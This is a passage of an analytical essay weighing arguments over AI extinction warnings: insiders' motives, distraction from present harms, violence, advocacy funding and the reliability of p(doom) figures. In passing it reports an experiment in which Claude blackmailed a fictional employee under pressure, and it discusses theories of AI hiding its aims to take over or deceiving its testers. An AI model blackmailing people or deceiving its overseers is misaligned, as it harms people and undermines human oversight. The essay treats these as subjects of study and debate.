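The record is mixed on the first point. Hubinger and the other Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon still worked for the company and had an interest in its success. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his warnings in *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Hinton left Google to speak out. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he would gain if fear made investors value every leading laboratory more highly, but he would lose if they believed his claim that OpenAI was acting irresponsibly, or if governments took up the temporary ban he suggested.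 Ball, who thinks alarmism may work as salesmanship, believes Coxon and Hubinger were both sincere.

Anthropic's founders had far more money at stake. Fortune estimated that their pledge to give away 80 percent could be worth nearly $80 billion. If the pledge covers their shares, the shares would be worth about $100 billion, and the founders would keep about $20 billion. The pledge weakens personal greed as a motive, but founders who want to give money away still have reason to want more of it.

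The timing of Coxon's resignation looks suspicious, but it could be a coincidence. The State of AI pointed out that Coxon resigned a few weeks before Anthropic was due to publish its prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders. In November Anthropic completed what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. AI companies nearly always have something to sell. Suppose a company has a product launch, funding round or share offering every six weeks, and we count a warning as suspicious if it comes within two weeks of one, before or after. Four weeks in every six then qualify, so two-thirds of warnings would look suspicious even if nobody had planned their timing. A fair test would collect several years of warnings from AI companies' staff and check whether they fall near such events more often than chance would predict.

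The warnings also vary in content. In 2023 Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history, which flatters the company attempting it. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is harder to read as an advertisement. Fortune's headline that Anthropic's prospectus lists the end of humanity among its risk factors is weak evidence for either side. A company that leaves a risk out of a prospectus may be sued, so its lawyers have reason to list everything, whatever the executives believe.

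Jones also suspects regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Many regulatory costs are the same for companies of every size, so a $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. Amodei's proposal for common limits partly fits this suspicion, since it would need an exemption from antitrust law and might protect the companies already in the lead. Other proposals fit it poorly. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of extinction, helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill described by Bareis and colleagues. The bill would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it.

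Even a proven motive would not settle whether a warning is true. If an executive would give a warning whether or not it was true, the warning is not evidence for or against catastrophe. The same applies to reassurances. Yann LeCun called the rhetoric of AI doomers "dangerous and unethical" while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which also sells AI.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

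Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in *Prospect* that regulations built around a "future fantasy" make people "lose sight of where the real power lies". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but would not rule out catastrophe.

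The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

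Participants then rated various harms. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. For "likelihood", they rated how likely the harm was in the next ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added the last two questions after the first experiment because they realised that the capability question might mix likelihood and impact together. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

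| Belief | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
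| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If extinction talk distracted readers from immediate harms, the seven effects on immediate harm should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. On that measure, the headlines may have made present harms seem less serious. Study 3 had more participants and did not reproduce the fall, but its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of up to 0.2 points is still compatible with its result.

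In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, which is strange if they were imagining human extinction. Perhaps a ten-point scale could not capture the difference, or perhaps they pictured something milder than extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

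The experiments can't show much more than this. Reading five headlines once is different from living through weeks of coverage. People can also rate one worry higher without rating another lower, whereas front pages have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

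The events of 2023 are mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings draw institutions away from other AI harms. After a spring of extinction headlines, the British government held an AI summit at Bletchley Park that focused heavily on extreme risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. The extinction warnings didn't stop this grant, but it might have been larger without them. They might also have helped, because alarm about one danger from AI could make funders more interested in all of them.

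### Panic and bad law

Lewis regards fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include a magazine that announced in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and a pundit who warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. He blames these panics on people's appetite for scary stories, the disregard for expertise on the internet, and the memory of nuclear weapons, which led people to expect catastrophe from technology. He would not mind the stories if they only entertained people, but he thinks laws based on them would stifle economies and hurt the poor more than the rich.

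A list of failed panics is useful only if it also includes the warnings that came true. Lewis's list is less one-sided than he suggests. The pundit overestimated the deaths, at least by Lewis's figure of 7 million from COVID-19, but a pandemic did begin within about a year of the warning. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential risk, which people reduced by dismantling weapons. Every prediction of human extinction on any list must have failed so far, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

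Lewis spends little time arguing that the warnings about AI are false. He writes that the question "is not whether they are right, since they are not", and moves on to why people make them. But his case against regulation depends on the warnings being false. A costly law would be wasteful if the danger were zero, but could be worthwhile if it removed even a small chance of an enormous loss.

Weiss-Blatt gives more specific examples of inflation. In the documentary, an interviewee says that Anthropic's model Claude learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got that result. Her account suggests that such behaviour would be rarer in ordinary use than the interviewee's version implies, though it could still occur. She also rejects the slogan that a sandwich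 is more heavily regulated than AI, since laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination already apply to AI.

She also applies the marketing argument to campaigners, calling their work "panic as a business". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder Tristan Harris appears prominently in the film. The Musk Foundation supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros in 2021. Viewers would benefit from knowing this, but it has no more bearing on whether what Harris says is true than Coxon's shares have on whether his thread is true.

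### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Some opponents of regulation also accuse people who warn about extinction of encouraging violence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of an AI company's chief executive on 10 April 2026. He then allegedly struck the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and said that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The executive was OpenAI's Sam Altman, and KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported a small fire at the gate and no injuries.

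Two days later the White House adviser and technology investor Sriram Krishnan told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. There is strong evidence that fear of extinction shaped the attack. Police found Moreno-Gama carrying a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that the document had a section on "our impending extinction".

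His ties to organised campaigners were much weaker. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) first described him as an apparent follower of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and then added the group's denial. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In one message he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

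He pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO's home pleads not guilty*. In July she said he had been in acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Her explanation and Krishnan's could both be partly right, since a person in psychosis may take the subject of his fears from the news.

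Other incidents make the pattern less clear. Two days after the attack, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, and Thubron reports no motive connected with AI. The same month, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* described a gunman who fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". If angry rhetoric caused that attack, the more likely source was the complaints about present harms that critics of the industry want people to hear more often.

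Weiss-Blatt's argument about radicalisation is more careful than Krishnan's. She told Fortune that a leader of PauseAI's American branch was "never advocating violence" but was "raising the stakes about doom". High stakes can make ordinary restraints seem trivial. Weiss-Blatt quotes a co-founder of another group, Stop AI, who said on a podcast in 2024 that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. A year later the group expelled him, saying that he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence.

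Campaigners answer that violence is wrong and would not make anyone safer. Zvi Mowshowitz condemned the attack in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. PauseAI also condemned it, and argued that people without peaceful outlets are more likely to act alone. Weiss-Blatt also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was asking states to enforce a ban, not readers to attack anyone, although a disturbed reader may miss the difference.

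Very few people who fear AI become violent. Quinnipiac's September poll implies that roughly 100 million American adults are very concerned about human survival. But even if only one listener in 50 million turned violent, a warning that reached 100 million more people would on average produce two more attackers. An accurate warning would carry the same risk as a false one, so the risk is a reason to take care in how warnings are phrased and whom they blame, not evidence that they are wrong. In a post after the attack on his home, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

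## The case that the warnings should spread further

Some people who fear extinction from AI think the public has heard too little about it, partly because those who know most speak too softly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued this in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, shortly before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI, a British campaign group, shares his view and briefs legislators on the risk of extinction. They argue that the danger is very large, that the public doesn't know what people close to it believe, and that a democracy needs an informed public.

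### From danger to democratic control

In a Time magazine article quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Few supporters of louder warnings are as certain, but their case requires only that the danger is substantial and that nobody yet knows how to remove it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a thread in which Samuel Marks of Anthropic made the second point, writing that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

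The 2024 survey of AI researchers suggests that many people close to the technology share the fear. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the risk from Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20 percent), Dario Amodei (10 to 25 percent) and Elon Musk (about 20 percent), though some people who give such figures mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control rather than extinction. Yann LeCun thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than nuclear war. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that counting experts is a poor substitute for evidence. Still, the count shows that the fear is not a fringe opinion, and Soares uses it this way when he advises people to ask dismissive listeners what they know that the Nobel laureates don't.

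The claim that the public has not heard the warnings stated plainly is partly right. Soares describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a greater worry. This resembles Coxon's charge that AI researchers tone down their fears for the press. But three months before his post, 27 percent of American voters already thought extinction by AI likely, so the idea was not new to them. Many people seem to have missed that the builders of AI believed it too.

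The last step concerns who should decide. According to Stanciuc's summary, Coxon argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. If legislatures are to share in that decision, they and their voters need to know what is at stake. ControlAI (2026) adds that countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence unless leaders and the public are convinced of the danger. This step calls for an informed public, because a voter who has learned only that AI might kill everyone cannot judge whether a ban, a safety audit or a treaty would help.

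Soares also thinks that plain speech works better than caution. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too mild. He thought politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, and he quoted Senator Ted Cruz's complaint that such rules would put America behind China. He admits that the veto fits both views. Cruz later called Coxon's thread "highly concerning", which fits Soares's view better, although the attack on Hugging Face had happened in the meantime.

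His other evidence comes from readers of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. They also emailed celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey, but few answered, and most elected officials declined to comment. The praise shows that some serious people will accept a blunt message, but it is weak evidence of how most people react to one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a test on 3,467 British adults in which extinction was the AI harm that did least to make people willing to act.

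### Unequal errors

Supporters of louder warnings also argue that if people heed a false warning, they only worry needlessly, but if they ignore a true one, everyone may die. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

Suppose a false warning makes a billion people worry for an hour. Even if an hour of worry were as bad as losing an hour of life, the total harm would equal that of about 2,900 people each dying 40 years early. False alarms can do other harm, such as leading to bad laws, but that harm would have to be enormous to match 80 million deaths.

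However, this comparison is based on the warning removing the whole risk. If publicity lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, which still far outweighs the harm from worry. But it would prevent none if it left the risk unchanged, and it would cause 800,000 if it raised the risk by the same amount.

A warning could raise the risk by persuading governments that they must build the technology first. Soares reports that Vice President J.D. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, shortly before an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause AI development. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance was set on a suicidal race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real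 problem.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about the stakes without counting future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety measures. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per head of about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

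Jones then works out what share of income, *s*, people should spend on reducing the risk:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones starts with a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption. The right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of income. In his fuller model, spending can remove at most half the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best share to spend is then 15.8 percent a year for ten years.

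These results justify research and precautions. They justify publicity only if it leads to them.

Critics reply that multiplying a small probability by a huge loss can justify alarm about anything. Suppose someone invents a story that a new paint has a one in ten million chance of killing everyone. Multiplying that chance by eight billion people gives 800 expected deaths, although there is no reason to believe the story. Yudkowsky named the extreme case "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger promises a vast reward in return for your wallet, and however little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough to make handing it over look worthwhile. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published by From the New World, suggests that a political campaign about Pascal's original wager, on the existence of God, might be more honest than one about AI.

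The usual answer is that estimates of AI risk are not tiny. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely guard against much smaller risks. Nobody thinks it foolish for pilots to rehearse for engine failure, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of it. Astronomers track asteroids although the chance of a planet-killing collision is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging do not apply to risks of one in a million or more, and Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent is 100,000 times that threshold.

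*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that this answer is incomplete, because what matters is the chance that your action makes a difference, not the size of the danger. Suppose 10,000 campaigners together could cut a 10 percent risk to 9 percent. Each would have, on average, a one in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is at Lewis's boundary. That is similar to the chance of casting the deciding vote in some elections, and most people don't consider voting a Pascal's mugging.

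Jones's model shows that one can take a large loss seriously without fearing every story. If his other baseline assumptions stay the same, optimal spending falls to zero once the risk is below about 0.24 percent, because even the first dollar would not reduce the risk enough to justify spending it, so the paint would get no money. But this answer to Pascal's mugging still assumes that the estimates have some basis. A made-up estimate of 10 percent distorts the calculation far more than a made-up estimate of one in ten million.

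### Campaigns that amplify on purpose

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman and Amodei signed it. *Cheat sheet*, a handout for people meeting American legislators, lists the statement's "695+" signatories among the "key stats to drop".

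In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez explains how ControlAI uses the statement. When a campaigner says that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks how, and the campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. So García Martínez hands over the list of names first. Like the announcements in the urn experiment, the list conveys verdicts without evidence. Of the more than 70 British parliamentarians briefed by mid-May 2025, one in three publicly supported the campaign. ControlAI now puts the figure at about one in two and counts more than 110 British supporters. Lawmakers who accept a briefing may be more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation.

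Books and films reach people who would never attend a briefing. Soares asked supporters to preorder his book because making the best-seller lists would help it get national attention. A trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million YouTube views when The Philadelphia Inquirer published *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

Campaigners also pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow, which drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

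The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh founded with Austin Chen, trains creators. Singh's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* describes its first eight weeks, from January to March 2026, when 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants made over 260 pieces of content, with an estimated 7 million views. *The Frame Fellowship* advertised free flights, housing and meals, and a stipend. In return, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, fellows had to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. Six in ten later received funding or contracts, some from ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. A second group of 14 started on 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned. Coxon's first post got about 24 times as many views in five days as all the first group's content got in eight weeks.

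Other AI safety videos cost more. Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, reports that the channel Rational Animations received about $4.4 million in grants and that AI in Context spent $126,000 on a single video, including staff time. Both sums are small beside the industry's political spending. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) describes two pro-industry groups that each planned to spend at least $100 million on the midterm elections. But donors worried about extinction have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on research groups and persuading elite institutions.

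To help donors compare videos, Abramovitch multiplies the minutes people watch by scores for how important the audience is, how well the video conveys an important message, and how closely that message matches the donor's values. By this measure, a good channel delivers 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while a Super Bowl advertisement delivers about 8 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. One creator replied that errors in the data had cut his score from 389 to 18, and that some podcasts buy advertising that inflates their views. A more basic problem is that the formula has no score for accuracy, so a misleading video that a donor liked could score as well as a careful one.

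Trying to reach more people can affect the message, as it did for Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. Spartz then found a more frightening detail deep in the experiment's research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views.

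Rules on disclosing payment vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* requires creators to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform. Singh's account of Frame mentions no such rule, and a fellow's stipend pays for their time in general, so viewers may not connect it with any one video. The industry's side has the same problem. AI Directory's *Report super PAC linked AI executives paid TikTok influencers* describes a campaign that paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI. Even when payment is disclosed, viewers can't tell from the disclosure what the presenter thinks. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

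### What insiders know and who becomes one

Campaigners rely heavily on warnings from people inside AI companies, but safety teams attract people who are already worried. Suppose 90 of a team's 100 members were worried when they joined and 95 are worried two years later. At most a small part of that 95 percent comes from anything they saw at work, even though "95 percent of the team is worried" sounds like a finding about AI.

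The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* divides AI lab staff into those who joined because they fear AI and those who joined because they love building it, and puts Coxon in the first group. He worked on pretraining, so worry is not confined to safety teams. Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, notes that people in the field have written about the danger since the mid-2000s. That suggests they are sincere, but it also means many of them held the belief before advanced systems existed to observe.

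Insiders see things that outsiders cannot. Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Its staff could learn how that model behaved months before anyone else. Still, Hubinger's 10 percent estimate concerns systems that nobody has built. He can learn something about where the technology is heading from an unreleased model, but much of his estimate must come from argument. Access also does not guarantee good judgement. Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

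One video-maker's change of mind shows how hard it is to tell whether people who work on AI safety are worried because of the evidence or because worried people choose that work. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an employee of an organisation that makes AI safety videos describes privately doubting the extreme scenarios, with a p(doom) of 5 to 15 percent based mostly on feeling, until the attack on Hugging Face ended those doubts. The writer had already chosen to work on AI safety, but it was an event that changed their mind. However, that event was public knowledge, and the writer credits its vividness as well as what it showed.

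Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned is just as hard to interpret. They may have seen more. But Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company, and colleagues who thought the fear overblown may have left. Comparisons over time would help:

| Comparison | If selection explains most of the worry | If inside knowledge explains most of it |
|---|---|---|
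| The same employees when hired and two years later | High from the start, with little change | Rises as they work with new models |
| Similar employees with and without early access to a model | About equal | Higher among those with access |
| Outsiders before and after the model's release | Stay less worried than staff | Move towards the staff's estimates |
| Sceptical evaluators before and after working inside a company | Little change | Become more worried |

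Inside knowledge could also reassure people, and the changes in the last column would then run the other way. The surveys would need to be anonymous and to keep following people who leave. Otherwise, a company whose calmest staff had quit would seem to be growing more worried. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators makes the last comparison possible at Anthropic, if some of the evaluators start out as sceptics. The second comparison would be the most convincing if a company randomly chose which employees tried a new model first.

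## The case against extinction percentages

Someone can think AI is dangerous and still distrust figures such as Hubinger's 10 percent. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that estimating the chance of annihilation is useless, but that disasters such as AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure deserve debate. The fullest argument against the figures is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts, but they don't want governments to restrict AI on the basis of those forecasts.

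Some people who work to reduce the danger agree. Isaac King calls p(doom) "an actively harmful term" in *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He thinks that insiders use it to signal group membership, that outsiders mock it, and that nobody can be sure what it means.

### What the number leaves out

People disagree about which outcomes count as doom. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20 percent and the chance of "some sort of catastrophe" at roughly 70 percent. A reporter could honestly call either figure his p(doom). Another common definition of doom, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, could include a comfortable future in which people no longer decide anything important.

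The figures also cover different periods. Hubinger's estimate is for the next decade, while *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hinton's 10 to 20 percent covers three decades. Although the two estimates sound alike, if Hinton's midpoint of 15 percent were spread evenly over thirty years, about 5 percent would fall in the first ten, half of Hubinger's minimum. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the chance that AI kills everyone at any time in the future.

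People also disagree about which causes count as AI doom. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, some people would include that, while others would include only cases in which the AI itself escaped control. King has also seen people use the term for nuclear war and climate change.

Finally, forecasters rarely specify what they assume people will do about the danger. Someone may say 5 percent because she expects governments to act on the warnings, but would say 30 percent if she expected them not to. Astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating how likely an asteroid is to hit Earth if nobody deflects it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a product.

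Suppose Ana and Ben make the same forecasts. Both see a 60 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 50 percent chance that people would then quickly and permanently lose control of it. Both think that everyone would die in one in six of those cases, and that a treaty would halve the chance of anyone building superintelligence. Asked for the probability of doom, Ana reports 5 percent because she counts only extinction, while Ben reports 30 percent because he counts any permanent loss of control.

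| What "doom" means to the speaker | Calculation | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050, with a treaty | 0.3 × 0.5 × 1/6 | 2.5% |
| Extinction by 2050, without a treaty | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/6 | 5% |
| Permanent loss of control by 2050, without a treaty | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| Permanent loss of control, if someone builds superintelligence | 0.5 | 50% |

A journalist who compared the top and bottom rows would report a twentyfold disagreement between people who have none.

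### Three missing supports

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that nobody has a sound way to arrive at the number, and clearer definitions would not change that. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a set of past cases known as a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's technology, not the systems people fear.

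A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones should occur and how much damage they would do. There is no comparable theory of how an AI company loses control of its models.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that more news about AI may not settle how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose one theory holds that AI systems will hide their aims until they can take over, and another that institutions will keep them in check. Both predict no catastrophe so far. If they predict everything else we have seen equally well, someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety should still hold those odds. Some events may even push people's estimates further apart.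 When a model finds hundreds of security flaws, one person may see a weapon and another a way to repair software.

A commenter on the essay replied that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics do bear on which theory is right. This seems at least partly correct. For example, the two theories should lead to different predictions about whether models deceive their testers more often as they become more capable, and researchers can check that. The essay suggests that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs that both would interpret the same way.

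Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction from AI, and they argue that a forecaster can have a good track record and still habitually exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. The first reports it exactly, while the second never reports less than 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so only one in a hundred falls below 1 percent, and exaggerating those barely worsens the second forecaster's overall score. Proving that she is the worse of the two would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

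Their conclusion that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration goes too far. The numbers are so large because most of the imagined events are not rare, and because the two forecasters predict different ones. A test using rare events could be much shorter. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, she has probably been exaggerating, since the chance of that result would be only 5 percent if her figures were right. Such a test would still show only how well she judges events like floods or coups, not how well she judges AI.

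Scoring rules can also encourage exaggeration. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of her range. Betting is no better as a check on people who say the danger is high, because they don't expect to be alive to collect their winnings if they are right.

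Without these supports, a p(doom) expresses how confident the speaker feels. Axios reported that Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites an investment strategist who told CNBC that AI had a 50/50 chance of destroying humanity by mid-century. Viewers would understandably have taken the figure for an estimate of how often such things happen.

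### Why people want a number anyway

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, answers in the group's *FAQ* that policymakers cannot avoid guessing, because rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on how much harm it will do.

A decision can imply a probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. Its expected savings exceed its cost if that chance is above 2 percent. A legislator who votes for it purely on financial grounds, while refusing to give a probability, is acting as if the chance were at least 2 percent.

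Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, wrote *A case for nuanced risk assessment* in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that numbers are more informative than vague words, let people see how opinions change, and make forecasters accountable. Vague wording such as Paul Christiano's "meaningful risk" can hide a disagreement that figures would expose. The accountability argument is weaker for extinction, since nobody could score the forecast afterwards, but it works for predictions about steps that might lead to it.

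Numbers don't always prevent misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

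The essay recommends policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and it puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. One reader fairly objected that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also work if it is high. The essay also says that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast without a reference class or a scored record.

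### "Half of AI researchers"

Surveys seem to avoid the weakness of individual guesses. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. By the following spring, campaigners were saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

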